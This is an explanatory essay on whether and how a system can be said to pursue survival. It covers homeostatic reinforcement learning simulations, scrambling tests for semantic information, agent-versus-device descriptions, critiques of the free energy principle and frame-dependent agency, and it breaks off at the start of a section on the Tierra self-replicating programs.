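With *m* and *n* both equal to 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance from the ideal state. Keramati and Gutkin preferred values with *n* greater than *m* and both greater than 1, because these reproduce several facts about animals. For example, if *n* = 4, *m* = 2 and the agent has a single need, its drive is the square of its deficit. A unit of food is then worth 5 to an agent that is 3 units short, 3 to one that is 2 short, and 1 to one that is 1 short. It is worth −1 to an agent that needs nothing, because eating would carry it past its set point. Thirst reduces the value of eating. If the agent that is 3 units short of food is also 3 units short of water, the same unit of food is worth only about 2.9.

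The exponents also determine the agent's attitude to risk. An agent that is 2 units short gets a reward of 3 from one unit of food. An even chance of two units or nothing provides the same amount of food on average, but the average reward is only 2, so the agent takes the certain unit. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent choosing where to spend its time between two compartments with equal average payoffs learned to prefer the less risky one.

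They also proved that an agent that maximises its total reward thereby minimises its total deviation from the set points, provided it discounts the future. Discounting means multiplying the reward at each later step by a further factor γ, which is less than 1. A rearrangement of the sum shows why this matters. Over an unending run, with the drive bounded, the total discounted reward is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1})\right]=D(H_0)-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D(H_{t+1})$$

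The agent can't change its starting drive, *D*(*H*₀), so it can increase the total only by reducing the discounted sum of later deviations. Without discounting, the intermediate gains and losses cancel, and the total over any finite run depends only on the first and last states. An agent that nearly starved partway through would then score as well as one that stayed comfortable, if both started and ended in the same states.

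The theory explains why an animal might act before it has a need. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, animals received a distinctive cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature faded over eight days. On the ninth day, the animals received the cue without the ethanol and their temperature rose above normal, which suggests they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response, because warming up early reduced its total deviation.

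### Stability is not quite survival

The formula defines stability rather than survival and has no term for death, although an agent that keeps close to its set points will often live longer. If the run ends when the agent dies, the agent earns nothing from then on, but a living agent also earns nothing while its internal state stays the same. A well-fed creature therefore earns the same reward whether a carnivore kills it or it stays well fed forever. A designer who wants the creature to avoid carnivores has to include injury among the internal variables or add a penalty for dying.

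One of the 2014 simulations shows the same gap. Keramati and Gutkin asked how an agent could learn to avoid fatal states without first experiencing them. Their agent started 30 units from its set point, with no prior knowledge, and could move its internal state one unit up or down at each trial. A long run of steps in the wrong direction was unlikely, and the agent was less likely to repeat a bad move when it returned to the same state. In a million trials, a single agent never went more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 agents that each ran for 1,500 trials, the largest deviation was 61 units. The simulation didn't set a fatal limit, so these results don't establish whether the agents avoided death. If the limit had been 50 units, at least one agent would have died. The agents could also return to safety whenever they chose, unlike a hungry creature with no food nearby.

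Some researchers have tried to connect drive to survival more closely. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) cite an argument that the drive function's properties are compatible with curves relating an animal's state to its probability of survival. This would justify the set points and exponents, but it wouldn't make the two goals the same. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurençon and colleagues (2024) describe a more direct approach, a study in which Yoshida treated homeostasis as a survival problem and maximised the probability of surviving several steps. Whether such a measure favours policy A or policy B depends on the number of steps.

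The formula also assumes that the agent should keep its state stable. In the peer reviews eLife published with the 2014 paper, a reviewer who identified himself as the author of the free energy principle, an influential theory of how organisms resist disorder, called it "a little self-evident" that methods of optimal control apply to homeostasis. He thought the deeper challenge was to explain why homeostasis should give rise to optimal control. Stating the goal exactly does not require that explanation.

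### Simulated animals that learn to walk to food

Early work on homeostatic reinforcement learning used simple choices such as pressing a key. Naoto Yoshida and his collaborators in Japan asked whether the same kind of reward could produce the movements of a whole body. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (2021), Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues compared several reward definitions and found that the change in drive worked best. Laurençon and colleagues note that a simple reward for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour. One likely reason is that such a reward is as large for a full agent as for a hungry one.

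The same four researchers developed the approach in *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (*Neural Networks*, 2024). Their simulated agents controlled their bodies through continuous movements, and some received images as well as other sensory input. According to the 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues, the agents learned to move their whole bodies as a side effect of regulating their internal state. Nobody rewarded them for moving, but they had to move to get food.

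In a follow-up the same year, *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) used a similar design to study diet. They simulated a four-legged animal with eight joints in a walled area containing ten red and ten blue balls of food. The animal had an internal level for each of two nutrients, with a set point of zero. In the basic version, both levels fell by 0.00015 at each step, and eating a ball raised the level of the matching nutrient by 0.1. The animal sensed its posture and joints, the distance to the nearest balls in each direction, and its nutrient levels. A neural network turned these readings into forces on the joints 20 times per simulated second.

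Here the designers did specify death, which occurred when either nutrient level went below −1 or above 1. A run ended when the animal died or had lasted 60,000 steps, which is 50 minutes of simulated time. An animal that started at its set point and never ate would starve after about 6,700 steps. One that ate eleven balls of the same colour in quick succession would die of excess.

The reward was 100 times the fall in the drive, which in this study was the sum of the squares of the two nutrient levels. A blue ball was worth about 9 to an animal whose blue level was −0.5 and about 1 to an animal whose blue level was −0.1. To help with training, the researchers also subtracted small penalties for effort and for tilting the body. The reward therefore included slightly more than homeostasis, which they describe as the animal's sole objective.

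After training, Yoshida and colleagues copied an experiment from nutritional biology in which an animal can eat only one food, with the wrong balance of two nutrients. It can't get the right amount of both, so it has to compromise. Biologists have found three patterns in locusts. Some get as close as they can to the ideal totals. Others stop when the excess of one nutrient equals the shortage of the other. A third group eats until it has enough of one nutrient and ignores the other. Yoshida and colleagues reproduced all three patterns with a single reward rule by changing only the metabolism. For example, the second pattern appeared when a surplus of one nutrient could make up for a shortage of the other.

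The animals did not recalculate what their survival required when conditions changed. In the test, balls of every colour contained the same mixture. Some animals that were short of blue nutrient kept collecting blue balls, as they had learned to do in training, and took in far too much red nutrient.

In another experiment the researchers kept the metabolism fixed and varied the weights of the two needs in the drive, from equal to 16 to 1 in favour of blue. As the weight on blue grew, the animals let their red level drift further from its set point, and their diet moved towards the third pattern. A red level outside the limits would still have killed them, but the reward now gave red very little weight, which shows how far a drive can depart from the survival it is supposed to serve. It is hard to tell how much this shortened their lives, because the researchers averaged intake only over runs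 that lasted 8,000 steps and left out diets on which fewer than ten of 20 runs lasted that long.

The set points matter as much as the weights. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) reports that moving the set point can abruptly switch the best strategy from one behaviour to another, even if the environment stays the same.

### What a bare instruction to survive leaves open

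Even if a designer has made none of these choices, "survive" rules out some actions. If one course of action gives a creature a better chance than another of being alive at each future step, it is better whether the creature cares about the next ten steps, its expected lifetime or a discounted total. The same reasoning applies to the creature's code or its lineage, but only to one at a time. For example, a parent that starves so that its offspring can eat does badly by the first row of the table but well by the last.

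When the measures disagree, the instruction does not determine what to do. It does not settle whether the creature in the valley should cross the river, or whether ten extra steps of life are worth having for a doomed creature. It also does not specify how to weigh one need against another, so an animal whose only food is unbalanced has no reason to prefer any of the three compromises.

Ackley and Littman specified the conditions under which the creature dies, but not how long it should aim to survive or how much risk it should accept. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's objective of the longest expected lifetime would settle both questions, and it would favour crossing the river. However, the creature's inherited way of scoring situations may not match any of the measures of survival.

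An observer could try to identify the creature's goal by offering it a series of choices like the one between policies A and B. A single crossing would reveal little, because the creature might be trying to increase its expected lifetime or its chance of surviving any fixed period of 25 steps or more. Varying the danger of the river and of the far bank would narrow the possibilities. If the creature crossed only when crossing improved its chance of surviving the next 50 steps, the observer could state its goal with some confidence. If its choices fitted no consistent measure, "it is trying to survive" would describe only the cases in which every measure favors the same choice.

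## Tell the pursuit of survival from mere lasting

Other things besides rocks survive without trying to. A candle flame keeps its shape for hours, although new gas continually replaces the old. The Game of Life is a simulated grid whose squares switch on and off by fixed rules. One pattern in it, the glider, consists of five "on" squares and reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. On an otherwise empty grid, it repeats this forever. If staying within the viable states were enough to count as pursuing survival, the rock, the flame and the glider would all be pursuing it.

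Watching things more closely does not help much, because observers only see what has lasted. Suppose 1,024 creatures must each choose left or right ten times, and a wrong choice is fatal. If they all choose at random, one survives on average. Somebody who met it afterwards might think it knew which way to go, because it had made ten correct choices in a row. But its chance of surviving another ten rounds is still one in 1,024.

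A system merely lasts if it continues to exist but nothing it does depends on whether it continues. An observer has to interfere with the system to detect that it is pursuing survival.

### Scrambling the senses

Suppose food appears at random on the left or right each round, and a creature that goes the wrong way dies. The creature has a sensor that indicates the correct side 90% of the time, and it goes where the sensor points. Its chance of surviving ten rounds is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

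An experimenter now replaces each reading with the result of a coin toss. The creature still moves every round, uses the same energy and goes left about half the time. The only difference is that its readings no longer depend on where the food is. Its chance of surviving ten rounds falls to 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and the average number of rounds it survives falls from nine to one.

| System | Chance of lasting ten rounds | Chance after scrambling |
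|---|---|---|
| Creature that follows its sensor | 0.35 | 0.001 |
| Creature that goes the opposite way | 0.0000000001 | 0.001 |
| Creature that ignores its sensor and chooses at random | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Rock | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |

The rock lasts longest, but scrambling makes no difference to it. Scrambling also shows that the survivor among the 1,024 was only lucky, because its choices never depended on what it sensed. It could not have shortened the lives of the randomly moving creatures in Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's simulations either.

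Scrambling the sensor is a better test than removing it. A creature without a sensor might stop moving, and its death would then show only that it needed to move. Similarly, a flame goes out without oxygen, but this does not show that it was using information about where the oxygen was.

A negative result is harder to interpret. If food were plentiful on both sides, scrambling would make no difference even to a creature that normally steers well. A creature with two equally good sensors might also survive the loss of one by using the other. The test is therefore informative only when the creature's choice matters and the experimenter has scrambled every source of information about it.

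A positive result is limited too, because it shows only that the creature's use of its senses keeps it alive. The same would be true of a creature that pursued food and had no concern with survival. But the test does rule out some candidates, such as a thermostat. If someone scrambles its temperature readings, the room may get too cold, but the thermostat will last about as long as before, so it isn't pursuing its own survival.

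### Semantic information

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) turned this kind of test into a general theory. Ordinary information theory measures how strongly two things are correlated, whether or not the correlation matters to either. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this syntactic information. They define semantic information as the part of a system's syntactic information about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to go on existing.

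To apply the definition, a scientist divides the world into a system and its environment, chooses a period of time τ, and chooses a viability function *V*, which measures how far the system still exists at the end of that period. The scientist then compares what actually happens with what would happen if the correlations were scrambled. The value of the information is

$$\Delta V = V_{\text{actual}} - V_{\text{scrambled}}$$

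Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate this with rocks, hurricanes and birds. Swapping rocks between fields hardly changes how many have crumbled after a year, so information has very little value for a rock. A hurricane is a harder case because it needs a continual flow of energy from warm ocean to cold air. But a hurricane moved to another patch of warm ocean would be in much the same condition an hour later, so information has little value for it too. Information has more value for birds that remember where they hid food. In an unfamiliar forest they could not find their stores, and more of them would die within the year.

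Like the hurricane, flames and gliders last without pursuing survival. A flame would burn equally well on a similar candle elsewhere. A glider never steers around obstacles, so its chances of surviving would be the same, on average, in other surroundings of the same kind.

The value can also be negative, as for the creature in the table that moves away from the food. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example is a mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims the other way. They count this as an advantage of the theory, since philosophers generally expect meaningful information to allow for error.

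### How much of the information matters

Scrambling all of a system's information about its environment shows whether that information matters, but not which parts of it matter. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore consider every way of blurring the distinctions that the system makes between states of its environment. They look for the one that removes the most information without changing the system's viability, and they call the information that remains semantic information.

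One of their models has an agent in the middle of a row of five locations, with food equally likely to be in any of them. The agent starts with complete information about where the food is, which amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. It moves towards the food and can eat it from one location away. If the food is in location 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat it at once, so which of those three it is in doesn't affect the agent's survival. The agent needs only to distinguish the left end, the right end and the middle three locations, which have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. That takes about 1.37 bits, so about 60% of the agent's initial information is semantic information.

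The agent in this model has its information from the start, like the bird that remembers its stores. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use a separate measure for information that a system picks up over time. For this measure, they leave the starting conditions alone and scramble the environment's continuing influence on the system. It fits the creature choosing between left and right, and also a bacterium that keeps sampling the water to find where food is more concentrated.

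### Measuring viability

The theory depends heavily on the viability function. Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose negative entropy:

$$V = \sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the system is in state *x* at the end of the period. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many states and low when it is concentrated in a few. Usually only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of a system's parts are viable. For the bacterium *E. coli*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that there are about 2^46,000,000 possible arrangements of its atoms for each one that makes a living cell. A system whose probability is widely spread is therefore very unlikely to be in a viable state. Entropy is also connected with heat and work, so using it lets physicists compare the benefit of information with the least energy needed to acquire it.

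Low entropy is necessary for staying viable but not sufficient, as the example of the creature choosing between left and right shows. If a scientist recognises only two states, alive and dead, the creature's entropy after ten rounds is about 0.93 bits with a working sensor, because its fate is uncertain, and only about 0.01 bits with a scrambled one, because it is almost certainly dead. Judging viability by low entropy alone would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that scrambling the sensor made the creature more viable.

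The result comes from treating death as a single state. A body's parts can be arranged in vastly more ways that leave it dead than alive, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert say the calculation should include the entropy within broad categories such as "alive" and "dead". If there are 2¹⁰⁰ times as many dead arrangements as living ones, scrambling lowers the creature's viability by about 34 bits, and the theory gives the expected answer.

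Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge another drawback: a system can keep its entropy low while becoming something else, since a human and a rhinoceros, for example, both have low entropy. One alternative is to measure the probability that the system is still in a viable state, as in the table, but scientists often can't specify the viable states of a real organism. Another is to measure how far the system is from thermodynamic equilibrium, the condition in which all net flows of energy and matter have stopped. But the standard measure of that distance needs an equilibrium to compare the system with, and systems that continually exchange energy with several sources may not have one.

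Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that scientists choose the measure, whichever one they use. They defend their choice because a viability function applies to any physical system and because nearly every goal requires its holder to continue existing. This is a good reason to measure existence, but a weaker reason to attribute a goal of existing. A chess computer also has to keep running to win, and nobody infers from this that it is trying to keep running.

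They nevertheless propose that a physical system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information. A thermostat, which Franklin and Graesser accepted as an agent, would score close to zero on this measure.

### A forager with a noisy sensor

Five years later, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) applied the theory to a simulated forager in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*. The forager moves at constant speed across a square area where food appears and decays at random. It uses fuel as it moves and dies when it runs out. When food is within range of its sensor, it turns towards the food and collects it once it is close enough. Sowinski and colleagues used expected lifetime as the viability function, which avoids the difficulties with entropy.

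Sowinski and colleagues added varying amounts of noise to the forager's sensor. At a noise level η of 0, the forager turns exactly towards the food. At η = 1 it turns in a completely random direction, and in between it can be wrong by up to 180η degrees either way. Each sighting provides log₂(1/η) bits of information about direction, so at η = 0.1 the error is at most 18 degrees and the forager gets about 3.3 bits. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels, starting each forager with half a tank of fuel.

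A little noise had almost no effect on how long the foragers lived, but beyond a critical level their expected lifetime fell sharply. They could probably tolerate a little noise because a forager can collect food from a short distance, so one that sets off slightly in the wrong direction still passes close enough. Like the agent in the row of five locations, a forager can do without some of its precision.

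The model also shows when the test would fail. Above a certain speed, the forager covers so much ground that it collects enough food to live practically for ever without aiming at any of it. Scrambling its sensor would then reveal very little. Sowinski and colleagues therefore studied speeds at which food was scarce enough to matter but not so scarce that every forager soon died.

These results come from a simulation in which the researchers controlled every variable. *The Physics of Life* (2025) describes a proposed experiment in a flow reactor and suggests using synthetic cells, which researchers can program to respond to chemical signals. Such experiments would show whether researchers can run the test on a system whose viable states are not written into a program.

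### Agents and devices

Scrambling requires control over what a system senses. An observer who can only watch can instead compare how well different kinds of description predict the system's behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) distinguishes two kinds. A device description gives the system's response to each input, while an agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system mostly chooses the best available action for reaching it.

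They began with three examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone could describe a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground, but would then have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. For a thermostat, the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, so it is much easier to predict by assuming it wants to win.

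To make the comparison exact, Orseau and colleagues let *M*_d be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over many device descriptions, and *M*_g its probability averaged over many agent descriptions. If the observer starts out thinking that the two kinds are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_d+M_g}$$

The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to what was directly in front of it. An agent aimed to reach one of the balloons but could make mistakes. The numbers below are negative logarithms of the two probabilities, so a lower number means a better prediction.

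| What the triangle did | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have been enough | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

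For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the difference of about 6.9 makes the agent description more than 900 times as likely as the device description. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" explains the wall-follower's movements without a goal, so a plausible goal, such as avoiding walls, isn't enough to make it an agent. The triangle that changed direction counted as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally. Otherwise its agent score was 92.1, which is worse than its device score (lower is better).

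They did not test survival as a goal, and it would often predict very little. Their method divides the probability equally among the actions that serve a goal equally well, so when a creature is well inside its viability kernel (the states from which it can still save itself), the goal of survival predicts its next move hardly better than chance. Near the edge it predicts much more. For example, if a creature with four possible moves at each step must take five particular steps in a row to avoid starving, and it takes them, the hypothesis that it is pursuing survival gives that path about 1,000 times the probability that random movement does. A device description such as "go towards food when hungry" might still predict the path equally well.

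The creature choosing between left and right is also a borderline case. "Go where the sensor points" is as simple as "go where the food is", so the creature, like the thermostat, fits both kinds of description. Yet scrambling has an enormous effect on it, so the two methods measure different things. Scrambling tests whether a system's responses keep it in existence, while comparing descriptions tests whether assuming a goal is the simpler way to predict those responses.

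The comparison also depends on what the observer already knows and can compute, so Orseau and colleagues call the result a subjective probability. If device descriptions can be arbitrary computer programs, then one of them can contain a planner that works out the best action for a goal. Any agent then has a device description that is longer by only a fixed amount, however long the observer watches. As one remedy, they consider penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute.

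### The free energy principle

The free energy principle, an influential theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed as an account of the brain, appears to remove the distinction between pursuing survival and merely lasting. It originally rested on the argument that organisms must minimise a quantity called free energy because otherwise they would not exist. In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) called this argument "somewhat tautological" and reversed it, claiming that anything that exists will appear to minimise free energy, and so will appear to act to preserve itself.

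The claim applies to systems that are ergodic and have a Markov blanket. A system is ergodic if, roughly, the proportion of time it spends in each state approaches a fixed value in the long run. A Markov blanket is a set of states that separates the system's internal states from external ones. Friston divided the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. A cell's membrane, for example, separates the chemistry inside the cell from its surroundings.

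A marble in a bowl of syrup illustrates the first step of the argument. If someone keeps jostling the bowl, the marble wanders but spends most of its time near the bottom. Let *p*(*x*) be the proportion of time it spends at position *x*. In simple cases like this one, its average movement at each point is proportional to the slope of ln *p*(*x*), so it tends to move towards the positions it occupies most often. It occupies them often only because gravity pulls it there, so saying that the marble prefers them adds nothing to the explanation.

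The Markov blanket brings in something like perception. Friston defined free energy as

$$F=-\ln p(s,a,\lambda)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(\psi\mid\lambda)\,\|\,p(\psi\mid s,a,\lambda)\big]$$

where *s*, *a*, *λ* and *ψ* stand for the sensory, active, internal and external states. The first term is the surprise, which is large when the system is in a state it rarely occupies. The second measures the gap between *q*, the beliefs about the outside that an observer can read into the internal states, and the beliefs that would be correct given everything on the system's side of the blanket. Friston argued that the internal and active states move as if they were reducing *F*. The system would then appear to infer what is happening outside it and to act so as to remain in its usual states.

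He supported this with a simulation of 128 particles that affected one another's movements and chemical states at short range. He chose eight strongly connected particles as internal and identified the particles that formed their blanket. Activity in the internal particles predicted the movements of some particles outside the blanket. When he stopped the internal, sensory or active particles from influencing their neighbours' chemical states, the cluster broke up.

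This resembles a scrambling test but shows less. The particles attracted one another only when their chemical states matched, so blocking those influences also weakened the attraction that held the cluster together. Cutting the bonds inside a rock would make it crumble too. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test instead scrambles a system's relation to its surroundings and leaves its inside unchanged.

Friston recognised that having a Markov blanket does not distinguish living things. He thought a candle flame could not have one, because the flow of gas destroys any pattern at its surface almost instantly. But he thought there were probably countless Markov blankets in the universe, and he asked whether this meant that lifelike behaviour was everywhere. He tentatively answered that living things have blankets with especially low entropy. He added that low entropy is not enough, since a petrified stone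 also has it but does not act on its surroundings.

Later work extended the idea without removing this difficulty. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, describe autonomous systems as having blankets within blankets, and argue that every living system has a Markov blanket. To distinguish living things from things that merely last, they would also need to explain why stones do not have one. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* holds that an organism's blanket need not coincide with its physical edge, and compares this to how a glider's "cognitive domain" extends beyond its own squares.

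### Whether the mathematics holds

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) questioned whether Friston proved even the weaker claim about appearances. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, they went through the 2013 argument step by step and found that publications on the principle had defined the Markov blanket in different ways. One definition concerns which states directly influence which others, and another concerns whether the internal and external states are statistically independent given the state of the blanket. They constructed systems that satisfy each definition but not the other.

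Biehl and colleagues also gave a counterexample to Friston's central lemma, even for systems that satisfy both definitions. According to the lemma, there is always a *q* with which an observer can describe the system's movements as reducing free energy. They took *q* to depend only on the internal states, as Friston's notation indicates, and found systems for which no such *q* exists. If *q* may also depend on the blanket, the lemma is true but trivial, because the observer can set *q* equal to the correct beliefs.

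Their third objection is to the claim that the system's apparent beliefs become correct. Friston inferred this from the fact that the gap between *q* and the correct beliefs stops changing as the internal states vary. But a gap can stay constant without being zero, so the apparent beliefs could remain wrong.

Biehl and colleagues objected to the attempt to show that agents that minimise free energy emerge from physics without being assumed. They did not claim to have refuted the general ideas behind the principle, and their objections do not affect models that simply assume such an agent. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues raised a more philosophical objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. They argued that a Markov blanket is originally a feature of a statistical model, and that treating it as a real boundary between an organism and the world requires a further argument.

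Friston and two colleagues replied to the technical critique in 2021, discussing how the result depends on which parts of a system influence one another and on whether inference is exact or approximate. Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley made a separate critique, which concerned linear systems. Two defenders of the principle, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, replied in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022). They accepted that the four critics had identified an ambiguity in earlier papers but argued that they had misinterpreted the role of surprise and free energy. They also said the resulting discussion had improved researchers' understanding of the principle's scope.

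Who is right about the proof matters less for telling the pursuit of survival from mere lasting. If the result holds for everything that lasts and has a blanket, describing a system as acting to preserve itself does not distinguish it from other things that last. If it holds only under further conditions, those conditions might pick out an interesting class of systems, but somebody would still have to show that meeting them amounts to pursuing survival.

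### Dennett's stances

The free energy principle concerns how systems appear, and on Dennett's view such an appearance may be all there is to having a goal. Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what something will do. Someone taking the physical stance uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up, while someone taking the design stance relies on what it is designed to do. Someone taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever its beliefs and desires make reasonable. Dennett thought the intentional stance works much better for some systems than for others, and that the systems it works well for are the ones that have beliefs and desires in any sense that matters.

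On this view, a creature pursues survival if we can predict its behaviour well, with reasonable effort, by assuming that it does. Orseau and colleagues tried to measure this. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) instead examines which attributions of beliefs and goals are consistent with a system's behaviour.

They imagined a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The theorist describes an environment the system might believe it is in, which need not resemble the real one, and an event that counts as success. If the system's behaviour makes success as likely as possible in that environment, the theorist may attribute those beliefs and that goal to the system.

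Every system has at least one such interpretation. For any deterministic system, the theorist can find an interpretation under which its actual behaviour is better than any alternative. It is enough to suppose that the system believes it will lose all chance of success if it ever does anything else. McGregor and colleagues also proved that an interpretation that fits now will still fit after the system's next observation, as long as the theorist updates the attributed beliefs suitably. Watching for longer therefore does not eliminate the trivial interpretations.

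This is a particular problem for survival, because the theorist can keep attributing the goal by adjusting the beliefs. A creature that walks away from the only food within reach may still be trying to survive, if it believes that the food is poisonous. If the theorist may attribute any beliefs, even the bacterium that swims away from food can count as pursuing survival.

McGregor and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the approach of Orseau and colleagues, because it shows that being optimal for some goal doesn't give a system's behaviour any special feature an observer could detect. The challenge is less serious than it may seem, because Orseau and colleagues never assumed that only agents have goal-based descriptions. They compared descriptions by how well each predicts behaviour, and gave the triangle only four possible goals in a known environment. Still, their results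 depend on those restrictions. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework can't rank one interpretation above another, which leaves out Dennett's idea that some are much more useful. They suspect the answer lies in limits on a system's memory and computing power.

The scrambling test avoids this problem because it doesn't involve attributing beliefs. It depends on whether the system continues to exist in the real environment, which McGregor and colleagues deliberately leave out. The fall from 0.35 to 0.001 is therefore the same however a theorist interprets the creature's beliefs.

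### Agency relative to a frame

The result of a scrambling test still depends on someone's choices. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this is true of every measurement of agency. They divide the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues into four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of them. They argue that deciding whether a system meets any of these conditions requires a prior commitment that could reasonably have been different. They call a set of such commitments a reference frame.

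To illustrate the boundary, they cite the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick may be part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, someone studying a learning program could count either its whole neural network or only the last few layers as the agent.

The source of an action depends on how an observer describes its causes. A bird seems to be the source of its own flapping, while a wall does not seem to be the source of its fall when a wrecking ball knocks it over. But Abel and colleagues point to earlier work on finding agents in causal models, in which the choice of variables determines whether the model contains an agent.

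They think the same problem is more serious for goals. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To exclude such cases, an observer needs a further principle, such as preferring simple goals or useful explanations.

Whether a system adapts depends on which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. A program that always gives the same response to the same input might seem adaptive because it responds differently to different inputs, or fixed because its rule for responding never changes.

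Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory fits this argument well, since they list similar choices, including the period of time. For the creature choosing between left and right, scrambling reduces the chance of survival by 0.40 over one round and by about 0.35 over ten. Over 100 rounds the reduction is less than 0.0001, because the creature would almost certainly have died anyway. The choice of boundary also matters. If an observer treats the creature and its food as a single system, the sensor's link to the food lies inside that system, and scrambling the system's relation to the rest of the world may have no effect.

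But a result can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A train's speed depends on what an observer measures it against, but once the observer chooses the ground, the speed is a fact about the train and the ground. Similarly, the effect of scrambling is a fact once someone has fixed the boundary, the period and the measure of survival. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also leave open how to choose one and suggest that predictive or explanatory power might decide it. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames to later work.

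Kolchinsky and Wolpert had already suggested that scientists could search for the boundary, period and starting conditions that give information the greatest value. If value is measured by the chance of being alive, the best period for the creature choosing between left and right is three rounds, over which scrambling reduces that chance by about 0.60. The same search would favour a boundary around the creature over one that also includes its food. This rule is a choice too, but an observer can state it in advance and apply it to every system. For a rock, information would have hardly any value over any period.

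*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) repeats the regress argument against leaving a system's boundary to an outside agent. This argument does not undermine Abel and colleagues' view, because an observer who chooses a frame only decides what to measure and does not create the agent. The creature would depend just as much on its sensor if nobody were observing it.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone is an inadequate guide, because external constraints can prevent a system from doing what it otherwise could. For example, scrambling a caged animal's senses for a day might not shorten its life at all if its food bowl is full, but the same animal would soon starve in the wild if it could not tell where food was. An experimenter who tested it only in the cage would wrongly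 class it with the rock. To avoid this, the experimenter has to consider a range of environments, including some where survival depends on what the animal does.

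## Separate what selection rewards from what the creature pursues

Scrambling a creature's senses can show that its responses keep it alive, but not that it aims to stay alive. Suppose half the creatures in a population inherit a tendency to approach green plants and half a tendency to approach red ones, which are poisonous. Eventually only the green-seekers are left. The population is now much better at surviving, but no creature in it has acquired a new aim, since each survivor approaches green plants just as it did before the others died.

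A commenter in the online discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* wrote that selecting things for success at X "doesn't necessarily produce thing-X-wanters". So a population selected for survival may contain no individual that aims to survive.

### Programs that copy themselves

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a system whose creatures are short programs that copy themselves. They share a block of memory, the "soup", which holds 60,000 instructions. Each creature has its own simulated processor, and the system runs each processor briefly in turn. A creature can write only to its own memory and to a second block that it requests for its offspring, but it can read and run any other creature's code.

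Ray wrote the first creature, the ancestor, by hand. It has 80 instructions, many of which only form patterns that mark places in the program. The ancestor searches for the patterns at its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and requests a free block of that length. It copies itself into the block one instruction at a time, then executes an instruction that makes the copy a separate creature. The first copy takes 839 steps. Its later copies take 813 because it doesn't measure itself again.

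After about 400,000 steps, there are about 375 creatures and the soup is 80% full. A part of the system that Ray called the reaper then starts to kill creatures by freeing their memory for others to use. Newborns join the back of a queue, and the reaper kills the creature at the front. A creature can move forward when one of its instructions fails, and back when it succeeds at either of two difficult instructions, so old and faulty programs tend to die soonest. Variation comes from random errors, including about one flipped bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

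### A reward that nobody programmed

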